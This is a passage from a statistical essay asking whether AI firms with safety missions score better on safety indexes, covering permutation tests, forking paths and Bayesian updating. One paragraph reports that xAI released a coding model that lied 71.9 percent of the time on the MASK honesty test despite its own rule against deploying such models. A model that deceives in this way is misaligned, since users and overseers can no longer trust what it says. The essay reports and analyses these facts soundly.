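| July index and transparency | 8 | 0.79 |
| Safety frameworks and transparency | 6 | 0.54 |
| White House promises and transparency | 6 | −0.26 |

Most of these correlations look high, but with so few firms, a small change in the rankings can move them a lot. With four firms, 0.80 is the highest correlation two rankings can have without being identical. The negative correlation comes almost entirely from IBM, which ranks first on transparency and last of the six firms on the White House promises. Without IBM, the correlation is 0.31.

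For the mission effect, the order of a few particular firms matters more than the overall correlation. Among the firms on the July index, Anthropic ranks first or second on every scorecard that covers it, always above Google and Meta. OpenAI's position is a little weaker because Google ranks above it on transparency.

The size of the lead varies across scorecards much more than the order of the companies does. In the White House study, the top six companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for large AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 81.7 percent, while the other four members (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 70.8 percent, a difference of about three indicators out of 30. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 40.7 percent. On that scorecard, the main divide is between the big developers and everyone else, and a founding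 mission adds rather little to a company's score.

### Shared evidence

Agreement among the four scorecards is weaker evidence than it would be if each team had gathered its own facts, because the Future of Life Institute's July index draws on work by the people behind the other three. SaferAI supplied the index's indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence it had collected, though the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. The research indicator uses a list of safety papers from AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, and the institute's staff added newer papers and firms that the site doesn't cover. Two of the benchmarks under Current Harms come from the Stanford center behind the Transparency Index.

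The White House study and the Transparency Index share two authors, and the study's method comes from the Index. Their rankings are still the least similar of any pair, so a common method does not guarantee agreement when researchers ask about different things.

The more serious overlap is that all four teams rely heavily on what the companies publish about themselves. If a company exaggerates how thoroughly it tested a model, that can raise its score on several scorecards, and the agreement between them will look like confirmation. The formula for effective sample size applies to scorecards as well as to firms. If the four scorecards' errors had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), averaging the scorecards would reduce error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones.

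### Disclosure and conduct

The Future of Life Institute admits it has trouble telling a firm that hides its practices from one that has poor practices. It can't check most company claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also can't grade some important things, such as how much a firm spends protecting its models from theft, because firms rarely reveal them.

The index is designed to give some points for disclosure. One of its 37 indicators is whether a firm answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The survey can also affect other grades, because reviewers can't give credit for a whistleblowing policy they don't know exists. The five firms that answered are the top five on the index. Answering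 may have raised their scores, but firms with more to show probably also have more reason to answer.

The study of White House promises goes further and counts only what companies published about themselves. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did the opposite. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Most companies also got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they make no models that generate either.

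A firm's safety framework can look better than its conduct. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 31 percent for describing how its models might cause harm, second only to Meta, but also note that xAI released Grok 4 without the test results its framework had promised. According to modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI then set a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

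A safety-branded developer has an extra reason to publish, because documents are the easiest way to show customers and recruits that it is careful. Part of its lead in the scorecards could therefore be a real effect of the mission on openness, with a smaller effect, or none, on decisions that nobody outside the firm sees. Openness has some value of its own, since outsiders can't criticize tests they have never read about. But someone who wants to know whether Anthropic would act on an employee's warning needs evidence about those hidden decisions.

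Comparing domains within the July index gives a rough check on whether the leading firms score higher only because they publish more. The institute describes Current Harms as a measure of demonstrated outcomes, and much of it comes from tests that outsiders run on the models. When the letter grades are converted back into numbers, Anthropic and OpenAI lead the other seven firms by 1.80 points on Information Sharing and by 1.38 on Current Harms. If the lead came only from publishing more, it should shrink far more than that. The order of the firms does change on Current Harms, where OpenAI has the same grade as Google DeepMind, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are well ahead of Meta, which beats them in most of the other domains.

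Even Current Harms is an imperfect measure of conduct, partly because its record of incidents depends on which firms journalists watch. The institute adds that benchmarks miss many real harms, including suicides that families have linked to chatbots. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats the index as a guide to how AI vendors are run and advises against using it to rank their products.

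Trackers that test models directly avoid some of these problems, and they can produce the opposite ranking. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that tests how models behave when they act on their own as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst on these tests, but developers of such models outscored other developers in every domain of the Transparency Index. Releasing a model's weights is thus associated with better scores on disclosure and worse scores on behavior, and a firm's decision to release them can affect both scores whether or not it has a safety mission.

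### How fast ranks move

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the safety index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The Independent reported that Alibaba Cloud was at the bottom of the December edition, just behind DeepSeek, but it ranked ahead of DeepSeek in July. The rank correlation for the eight firms in both editions is 0.79, mainly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places in the same order. Among the other five firms, the correlation is only 0.10.

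In December, four firms in the lower group (xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek) all had a D, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. xAI's drop to an F is a larger change, but it has several possible causes. The company did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. The index also added an indicator on incidents while reviewers were criticizing xAI because people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors. The reviewers also thought its tests for dangerous abilities had large gaps. Worse conduct, less disclosure and the changed index could each have lowered the score, and the published grades don't show how much each contributed.

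The scorecards also disagree partly because they assess companies at different times. The White House study stops at the end of 2024. The framework study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 among the models covered by the 2025 Transparency Index, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several generations since.

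Among the six companies in all three editions of the Transparency Index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but took the bottom two places in 2025, while Anthropic rose from the lower half to second. Some of this movement is due to changes in method, since the researchers began asking companies for reports in 2024 and rewrote the indicators in 2025. Anthropic did not write a report for the 2025 edition, so the researchers assembled one from public information. Its score fell by 5 points that year, while OpenAI's fell by 14 and Meta's by 29, so at least part of Anthropic's rise came from other companies' scores falling further.

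## Exact tests on nine firms

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two firms with safety missions, average 1.54 points more than the other seven on the July 2026 index. Even if safety missions had no effect on conduct, this pair could have come first by coincidence. An exact permutation test measures how likely that coincidence would be without assuming that scores follow a bell curve, an assumption nobody could check with nine firms.

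### Counting the assignments

The null hypothesis is that each firm would have received the same score with or without a mission. If so, moving the label "safety-branded" from one firm to another changes only which scores go into which average. An analyst can therefore list every way of giving the label to two of the nine firms and calculate the gap between the two averages each time. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the real one.

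The number of ways to choose k firms from N is

C(N, k) = N! / (k!(N − k)!)

which is 36 for two firms out of nine. Anthropic and OpenAI produce the largest gap, at 1.54 points. Anthropic and Google DeepMind come next with 1.36, and DeepSeek and Mistral are at the bottom with −1.12. Only one of the 36 pairs has a gap of 1.54 or more, so the p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. The test is one-sided, meaning that it counts only gaps in favor of the labeled firms, but counting large gaps in either direction gives the same answer here.

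A p-value is easier to judge when converted to coin tosses. Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, take its negative base-2 logarithm, which gives the number of heads in a row that would be equally surprising. A p-value of 1/36 gives 5.2, so the result is about as surprising as five heads in a row.

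The p-value of 0.028 is correct only if every pair of firms was equally likely to have the missions. If the chances were instead the invented ones used earlier to illustrate selection (one in two for each of the top three firms, one in twelve for each of the rest), Anthropic and OpenAI would be the pair with missions about 18 percent of the time, so the p-value would be 0.18.

The answer also depends on which firms count as safety-branded. The table gives the results for five defensible choices, first for all nine firms and then for the five with American owners.

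| Safety-branded firms | Gap, nine firms | p-value | Gap, five US-owned firms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1.10 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1.54 | 1/36 = 0.028 | 1.14 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1.56 | 1/84 = 0.012 | 1.33 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 0.88 | 7/84 = 0.083 | 0.20 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| All four | 1.13 | 4/126 = 0.032 | 0.58 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

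With all nine firms, the first three choices give almost identical gaps, but the p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.012. This happens because the smallest possible p-value is 1/C(N, k), where N is the number of firms and k is the number that are safety-branded. If Anthropic is the only safety-branded firm, the p-value can't be below 1/9, even if Anthropic had scored 4.0 and everyone else 0. A single safety-branded firm would need to be on a list of more than 20 firms for the p-value to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

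### American firms only

Limiting the comparison to American-owned firms holds country roughly fixed. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the gap shrinks from 1.54 to 1.14 points, so the low scores of the Chinese and French firms explain some of the gap but not most of it.

The p-value rises to 0.10, which sounds like a serious loss of evidence. But there are only ten ways to choose two firms from five, so 1/10 is the lowest p-value this comparison could ever produce, however large the gap. At the usual threshold, the test has no chance of detecting anything. (Counting gaps in both directions makes it 2/10, because Meta and xAI trail the other three by 1.33.)

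Classifying xAI as safety-branded weakens the result much more. The gap almost disappears, at 0.20 points, and half of the ten possible groups of three produce a gap at least as large. If Elon Musk's reasons for founding xAI count as a safety mission, the American firms' scores give almost no evidence of a mission effect.

### Leaving out one firm

Without OpenAI, Anthropic would be the only safety-branded firm among eight, and the p-value would rise from 1/36 to 1/8, or 0.125. Leaving out Anthropic instead has the same effect on the p-value. The gap stays large in both cases, at 1.35 points without Anthropic and 1.73 without OpenAI, and the second figure is larger than the gap for all nine firms. Leaving out any one of the other seven firms raises the p-value only to 1/28, or 0.036.

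*The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues, 2014) proposed a fragility index to measure how much a medical trial's result depends on a few patients. The index is the smallest number of patients whose outcome would have to change from no event to an event, such as a heart attack, for a significant result to stop being significant. In the paper's example, one of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, compared with nine of 100 on a placebo, and the p-value is 0.02. One more heart attack in the drug group raises it to 0.06.

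Walsh and colleagues applied the index to 399 trials from leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. About half of the trials that clearly reported how many patients they lost track of had lost more patients than their index. A trial of magnesium for heart attack patients had an index of 1 despite enrolling 2,316 people, and a later trial with more than 58,000 found no benefit.

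*Fragility Measures For Typical Cases* (2022) describes the fragility index as the minimum number of units whose outcomes would have to change to change whether a result is significant, a description that fits scores as well as yes-or-no outcomes. For the 1.54-point gap, that number is one. If OpenAI had scored 0.27 points lower, it would have tied with Google DeepMind. Two of the 36 pairs would then have shared the largest gap, and the p-value would have been 0.056. On the grading scale, 0.27 points is less than the step from a C to a C+.

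The index is not very informative here, though. Schröder and colleagues call it a transformed p-value that penalizes small studies, and in their sample of pediatric surgery trials, those with an index of 1 had p-values from 0.003 to 0.039. With two safety-branded firms out of nine, lowering one of their scores far enough always makes a significant result nonsignificant, so every significant result has an index of 1, however wide the gap. The size of the score change needed to lose significance, 0.27 points, is more informative.

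Results from large data sets can also depend on a few cases. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, search for the small set of observations whose removal would change a result most. They overturned several published findings in economics by dropping less than 1 percent of the data. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits. They advise readers to keep such results but to be less confident that the findings apply to somewhat different populations.

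Dropping even one of nine firms removes 11 percent of the data, so significance will nearly always be sensitive to removals. It is more useful to check whether the gap changes direction. Anthropic and OpenAI each outscored all seven of the others, so the gap keeps its sign as long as one of them and one comparison firm remain. But if xAI counts as safety-branded and only American firms are included, the gap falls from 0.20 to −0.20 without Anthropic and to −0.01 without OpenAI.

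### What so few firms could detect

The usual formula for a standard error shows how noisy the American comparison is. The scores of Anthropic and OpenAI have squared deviations from their average that add up to 0.072. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the figure is 0.925. Five firms minus two averages leaves three degrees of freedom, so

pooled variance = (0.072 + 0.925) / 3 ≈ 0.332

standard error = √(0.332 × (1/2 + 1/3)) ≈ 0.53

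Pooling assumes that scores vary equally in both groups. Using separate variances, as in the earlier estimate of 0.29 for all nine firms, would give 0.44 here. But then the variance for the safety-branded group would depend entirely on how close together two firms happened to score.

The gap of 1.14 is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, which would be statistically significant under a normal distribution. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend checking such a result by asking what a study of the same size would usually find if the true effect were a realistic size. That effect size has to come from outside the study, because a statistically significant estimate from a small sample is probably too large.

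No outside estimate of the mission effect exists, so suppose, purely as an example, that the true gap is 0.3 points, one step on the grading scale. The chance that a study will find a significant result is its power:

power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

Here D is the true gap, s is the standard error, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. With D = 0.3 and s = 0.53, power is about 9 percent. An estimate has to exceed 1.03 points to count as significant, so any study that detected the gap would exaggerate it, on average about fourfold. A study of this size would detect a true gap of 1.0 a little under half the time and, when it did, would overstate it by about 40 percent.

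Even these figures are too optimistic, because three degrees of freedom are too few to estimate the standard error well. Under the t-distribution, which allows for this, a gap must exceed 1.67 points to be significant, so the observed gap of 1.14 is not. Power for a true gap of 0.3 drops to about 6 percent, the exaggeration rises to about ninefold, and nearly three in ten significant results would have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin calculated similar figures for a published survey that found voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. They thought the largest difference anyone should expect was about 2 points.

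*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures help neither with designing studies nor with interpreting results, and recommends testing against the smallest effect that would matter instead of against zero. If that effect is 0.3, the analyst subtracts 0.3 from the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI and repeats the permutation test on all nine firms. Google DeepMind then moves ahead of OpenAI, and the p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. The nine scores are therefore fairly good evidence against a gap of zero and slightly weaker evidence against a gap of 0.3.

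### Labels that fit better

A small p-value for the safety mission does not rule out other explanations of the ranking. Here is the same test on the same nine scores, with the firms divided in other ways.

| Label | Firms with the label | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear founding safety mission | 2 | 1.54 | 1/36 = 0.028 |
| American owner | 5 | 1.15 | 3/126 = 0.024 |
| Frontier Model Forum member at the end of 2024 | 4 | 1.43 | 1/126 = 0.008 |
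| Answered the institute's survey | 5 | 1.25 | 1/126 = 0.008 |

All three rival explanations have smaller p-values than the mission, partly because there are more ways to choose four or five firms than two. The mission still has the widest gap. But a researcher who started with the theory that American ownership makes AI companies careful could have reported a slightly more significant result.

In the White House study, Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores of the 16 companies, which is one of 120 possible pairs, for a p-value of 0.008. But the six members of the Frontier Model Forum hold the top six places, which is one of 8,008 possible groups of six. P-values for groups of different sizes are hard to compare, so the share of variance that each label explains is a fairer measure. Forum membership explains about three quarters of the variance in the scores, and the safety mission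 explains about one third. Among forum members alone, Anthropic and OpenAI are still the top two of six, with a p-value of 1/15.

The date of signing is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Six of the seven early signers are also forum members, so the two labels apply to nearly the same companies. The forum may raise its members' scores, since it publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply. But Anthropic and OpenAI were among its four founders, so membership, like market position, may partly result from their missions.

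Researchers with thousands of cases would put all these factors into a regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed. With nine firms, even two controls leave too few to compare. Controlling for American ownership gives a mission effect of 1.14 points, the same as the gap among the five American firms, because no foreign firm has a clear safety mission to compare. Adding market position, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the leaders, cuts the estimate to 0.46. Google DeepMind is then the only firm in the comparison group, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/3.

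A third control, such as whether a firm is a division of a larger company, leaves no comparison firm, because Google DeepMind is a division and Anthropic and OpenAI are not. The software would still print an estimate, but it would infer the effect of a large parent on Google DeepMind from firms such as Alibaba Cloud. This assumes that a parent company has the same effect on a firm in London as on one in Hangzhou. Each yes-or-no control doubles the number of possible types of firm, so three controls create eight types for nine firms.

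### Forking paths

The earlier table of five labels and two lists of firms contains ten p-values, from 0.012 to 0.50, three of them below 0.05. The choice of scorecard affects the p-value just as much. If only Anthropic and OpenAI count as safety-branded, the p-value is 0.008 on the White House promises, 0.015 (1/66) on the twelve safety frameworks, and 0.32 on the Transparency Index, where 25 of the 78 possible pairs rank at least as well as these two companies.

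New scorecards keep appearing. Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that rates models on how well they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

Someone who ran all these tests and reported only the best result would be misleading readers. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how the p-value can be too small even when an honest researcher runs only one test. This happens if the researcher would have chosen a different test had the data looked different, because the p-value doesn't account for the other results that would also have led to a publishable finding.

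The classification of xAI shows how this can happen. An analyst who sees that xAI got an F might look again at its founding statement about understanding the universe and decide that this was never a safety mission. Had xAI received a B, the same analyst might have noticed Musk's long record of warnings about AI and counted the firm as having one. Each decision is defensible, but letting the score determine the label favors a positive result. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the label before seeing any scores, though that is hard for anyone who has followed these companies in the news.

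Experts disagree in this way even with excellent data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same records of 2,053 soccer players to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). The teams used 21 combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the spread in estimates.

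A larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), had at least five analysts reanalyse one claim from each of 100 published studies. It concluded that nobody should simply assume that a result from a single analysis would hold under other reasonable analyses.

Researchers have begun to repeat such experiments with AI agents as the analysts, as *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the agents' conclusions have varied about as much as those of human teams. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues found otherwise for people, but their analysts probably cared less about red cards than most observers of the AI industry care about Anthropic.

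One remedy is to run every defensible analysis and report them all. The red-card researchers advise this, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. The analysis of AI companies involves few enough choices to do this by hand. The gap favors the safety-branded firms in all ten analyses in the earlier table, but its size ranges from 0.20 to 1.56 points, depending mostly on how xAI is classified.

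### A large gap without a small p-value

Some of the gap's p-values are above 0.05, but that is not a good reason to dismiss it. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he is increasingly convinced that statistical significance is a bad way to summarize data. For AI companies, the p-value depends so heavily on the number of firms that it is a poor guide to the size of the difference, and the lack of significance in the American comparison is no evidence against a mission effect.

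The gap in the full index is large, separating an average of C+ from an average of D-. It's also large compared with the apparent effect of country. Among the seven firms without a clear safety mission, the American-owned ones average 0.69 points more than the foreign ones, and removing the foreign firms narrows the gap by only 0.39 points. To explain the remaining gap, a skeptic would need another factor worth more than a full grade point.

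The same result appeared in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, where Anthropic and OpenAI were the top two of eight firms, which gives a p-value of 1/28. It would be wrong to multiply this by the 1/36 from July and report odds of about one in a thousand, because the same two firms had the missions both times.

Repetition makes a grading fluke unlikely. If reviewers had put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind by accident in July, they probably would not have done so again in December, and the separate teams that scored the White House promises and the safety frameworks would not have agreed with them. Shared evidence weakens this argument a little, but the firms' published practices almost certainly do differ. But repetition can't remove a lasting confounder. If market position explains the high scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, they will score highest in every edition, whether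 or not a safety mission has any effect.

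## Bayesian updating from a few firms and single episodes

A p-value of 1/36 measures how surprising the July scores would be if safety missions had no effect. Most people instead want to know how probable a mission effect is given the scores. They also want to count single events such as the OpenAI board crisis, which a permutation test can't include. Bayes' rule can handle both, but the analyst has to supply a starting probability and judge how likely each event would have been with and without a mission effect.

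### A record of kept and broken promises

In its odds form, the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, so 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1 and 90 percent means 9 to 1. Prior odds are a person's odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are their odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival.

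Suppose frontier developers without a safety mission keep 40 percent of their costly commitments, such as a promise to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. One hypothesis is that a safety mission raises this to 60 percent, and the other is that it makes no difference. Each commitment that a developer with a safety mission keeps then multiplies the odds of a mission effect by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one it breaks multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, so one broken commitment cancels one kept commitment.

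Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the mission effect is real will be 88 percent confident after five kept commitments and 92 percent after six, if none are broken. Even if the effect is real, a firm would keep its first six commitments only about 5 percent of the time. If it breaks some, getting past 90 percent requires six more kept than broken, which takes 30 commitments on average. It's doubtful that any frontier developer has faced 30 such tests in public.

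A larger effect would take fewer observations to detect. If a mission doubled the rate at which a company keeps its commitments from 40 to 80 percent, four kept commitments in a row would be enough. A short record can therefore reveal a mission's effect if it greatly changes a company's behavior, but probably not if it makes the company only somewhat more reliable.

These rates are invented, and a more careful analysis would learn them from the record too. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of the online book *Integrated Inferences*, explains a standard way to do this, which can start by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable. After k kept and b broken commitments, the average of the analyst's beliefs about the rate is

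(k + 1) / (k + b + 2)

Under a uniform prior, a safety-branded developer that kept six out of six promises has a 7/8 probability of keeping the next one. If comparable firms without a mission kept three out of six, the probability that the safety-branded developer has the higher underlying rate is about 97 percent. Without any record for the other firms, it is only 88 percent. Ordinary companies' promises therefore matter almost as much to this comparison as Anthropic's, though far fewer people track them.

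### How one episode reverses a verdict

Suppose someone puts the odds that missions improve conduct at 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. Then a safety-branded developer does something that seems four times as likely if missions have no effect on conduct as if they improve it. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so this one event changes the odds to 1 to 2 and lowers the probability to 33 percent.

By the standards of people who use Bayes' rule for case studies, this is not a strong piece of evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend measuring evidence in decibels, as with sound:

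weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

On this scale, the supporter started at 3 decibels in favor and the episode counted for 6 against. Fairfield and Charman call 6 decibels "salient, but not decisive", and suggest about 30, a ratio of 1,000, for evidence that decides between two explanations. The supporter changed sides mainly because their initial belief was weak. The same ratio of 1/4 would move someone at 95 percent to 83 percent and someone at 20 percent to 6 percent, so neither would change sides.

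Still, how bad the event looks doesn't justify a ratio of 1/4. If most companies under the same pressure would have broken the same promise, with or without an effective mission, the ratio is close to 1 and the event should hardly change anyone's view. To defend 1/4, a critic has to argue that an effective mission would have prevented three out of four such events. Many people who believe missions have an effect never thought it was that large.

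How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the alternative it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the crime scene. The glove is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger to him, but much weaker if the other suspect is his bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. They therefore advise against testing a hypothesis simply against its negation, because "not guilty" covers several quite different explanations.

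"Missions have an effect" also covers effects of different sizes. In the table, a person gives equal probability to a large effect, a modest effect and no effect, and then learns that a safety-branded developer has broken a costly promise. The probabilities of this event under each hypothesis are again invented.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the broken promise | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mission effect | 33% | 0.1 | 8% |
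| Modest mission effect | 33% | 0.5 | 42% |
| No mission effect | 33% | 0.6 | 50% |

The probability of some effect falls from 67 to 50 percent. The probability of a large effect falls by 25 percentage points, while that of a modest effect rises by about 8. The likelihood ratio between a modest effect and none is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, which is less than one decibel of evidence against a modest effect. The person should give up the idea that the mission takes priority whenever it conflicts with business, but has learned very little about whether it makes any difference at the margin.

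### Episodes that belong together

Two damaging events at the same firm can look like strong evidence. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, multiplying the ratios gives 1/9, which lowers a 50 percent prior to 10 percent.

This multiplication is correct only if the second event was just as surprising after the first as it would have been on its own. For two events E₁ and E₂, the full rule is

combined ratio = ratio for E₁ × ratio for E₂, given E₁

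OpenAI's board crisis and the end of its superalignment team came six months apart, under the same chief executive. The crisis showed that the board had little power to resist him, so a later retreat from safety work was no longer very surprising, even to someone who believed that OpenAI's mission had some effect. If the likelihood ratio for the second event is 0.8 given the first, the combined ratio is about 0.27, and the probability that the mission had some effect falls from 50 percent to 21 percent. Treating the events as independent would have made that final probability about half as large as it should be.

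The link between the events doesn't have to be causal. Fairfield and Charman imagine a bag with two red marbles and one black one. Someone draws two marbles without looking and then sees that the second is black. The first must be red, even though the second draw could not have affected it. In the same way, an interview with a former employee and an older news story may give the same account because the employee read the story, or because the reporter spoke to the employee.

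They advise merging similar information from similar sources. In their study of a Chilean tax reform, they treated statements by a finance ministry official and a former president as one piece of evidence, since the two men would have talked and shared a view of events. By this rule, five resignations from one safety team in one month are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, particularly if the people who left had discussed the decision with each other.

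The order in which someone hears the evidence should not change their final estimate. A person who hears about the superalignment team first should find the board crisis less informative than if they had heard about the crisis first, and should end at the same 21 percent.

### A prior on the score gap

Bayes' rule also works for a quantity such as the gap in scores. Among the five American-owned firms on the July index, Anthropic and OpenAI lead the other three by 1.14 points, with a standard error of 0.53. Suppose there is an underlying gap, which would become visible if there were many more such firms. Before seeing any scores, an analyst might think that large gaps in either direction are improbable, and express this as a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation τ. Her best estimate after seeing the scores is

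posterior mean = 1.14 × τ² / (τ² + 0.53²)

The fraction is always below 1, so the estimate is smaller than the observed gap. The table, which uses unrounded figures, shows how much smaller.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mean | 95 percent range | Probability that the gap is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.22 to 0.51 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | −0.17 to 1.25 | 93% |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.02 to 1.81 | 97% |

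All three analysts have seen the same five scores, but one thinks the gap is about half a step on the grading scale and another thinks it is three steps. They disagree this much because, with only five firms, the choice of prior matters about as much as the data. If there were thousands of firms, the standard error would be tiny and the estimates would be nearly the same.

The middle row is probably the most reasonable. A standard deviation of 1.0 makes a gap of nearly two points in either direction quite possible, although the whole distance from Anthropic to Mistral is only 2.33. A standard deviation of 0.2 nearly rules out a gap of half a point, and that much certainty is hard to justify in advance. But even the middle row understates the uncertainty a little, because it treats 0.53 as exact when it is an estimate from five firms.

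All of these figures describe the gap between firms, and no prior on the gap can remove confounding. The gap is the mission effect plus whatever difference would have existed anyway, so the analyst needs a prior for each part. Suppose she gives each a separate normal prior, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her best estimate is then 0.37 points for the mission effect and 0.37 for the other difference. The scores measure only the total, so her priors determine how it is divided. If she had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to lead by 0.5 without their missions, because of their talent and money, her estimate of the mission effect would drop to 0.21.

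More firms would not solve this problem. If she knew the underlying gap exactly and it was still 1.14, her two equal priors would lead her to estimate the mission effect at 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Her initial standard deviation was 0.5, so even unlimited data on scores would remove less than a third of her uncertainty.

Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, deal with this by asking the analyst for more priors. Their framework combines comparisons across cases with detailed evidence from inside each case. It requires priors on the size of the effect, which cases were likely to receive the treatment, and how informative each kind of clue is.

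An example by Humphreys and Jacobs, in the *Supplementary Materials* for that article, shows why the beliefs about treatment matter. Imagine two equally probable theories about authoritarian governments. Under the first, an economic crisis always brings down a government, and nothing else does. Under the second, crises have no effect, and half of all governments fall anyway. A researcher looks at two countries, one that had a crisis and lost its government and one that had no crisis and kept it. This pattern has a probability of 1/2 under the first theory and 1/8 under the second, so the probability of the first theory rises from 50 to 80 percent after two cases.

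That result assumes that every government had the same chance of a crisis. Suppose crises have no effect but strike only governments that are already doomed. The pattern then has a probability of 1/2 under both theories, so the researcher has learned nothing. Likewise, anyone who thinks that safety missions mostly attract founders who would have been careful anyway should treat the top two scores of the two firms with missions as much weaker evidence that missions change behavior.

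### Where the starting odds come from

Fairfield and Charman offer several ways to choose a prior. The analyst can try to express what she already knows, give every hypothesis the same probability, or repeat the analysis with several priors. She can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds.

Equal prior probabilities are not neutral, because the probability they give to a mission effect depends on how the analyst lists the hypotheses. It starts at 50 percent if the list is "some effect" and "no effect", but at 67 percent if the list is "large", "modest" and "none", as in the earlier table. Fairfield and Charman found a similar problem in a published analysis of why countries have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Its author thought three explanations were about equally plausible, yet gave 40 percent to one and 60 percent to the other two together.

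Some people start instead from what similar companies do, and arrive at a low prior that a safety mission changes behavior. They argue that frontier developers are best treated as ordinary profit-maximizers. Only large technology companies and big investors can pay to train a frontier model, and they expect a return. A company that gave up much profit for safety would lose its money and computing power to a less careful rival. On this view, every company still at the frontier behaves as if profit came first, whatever its founders intended, and its charter and safety policies survive only because they have not yet reduced profits much.

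With a prior that low, even good evidence has a limited effect. *Bayesian Answers* illustrates this with a disease that affects 1 person in 100 and a test that is right 99 percent of the time. A person who tests positive has only a 50 percent chance of being ill, because as many healthy people as sick people test positive. Someone who thinks missions make a difference at one company in a hundred would likewise need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds.

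The profit argument is plausible for decisions in which safety is expensive. It applies much less to the rest of a company's conduct, because a reliable model is usually also a better product, and many safety measures cost little. The argument also assumes that investors can enforce their wishes, which may be less true at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote the other shareholders on most matters. A prior of 20 percent for a sizable effect on costly decisions seems defensible, while 1 percent seems too low.

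From 20 percent, it would take nine kept commitments in a row to pass 90 percent, compared with six from an even start. People who make the profit argument often cite the OpenAI board crisis and the end of the superalignment team as evidence. Anyone who adopts a low prior because of these disputed episodes, and then lowers it further on the same evidence, is counting them twice.

### Two episodes from 2026

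A verdict also depends on when the analyst stops collecting evidence. Two episodes in 2026 appear to be evidence for a mission effect, one at each of the clearly safety-branded developers.

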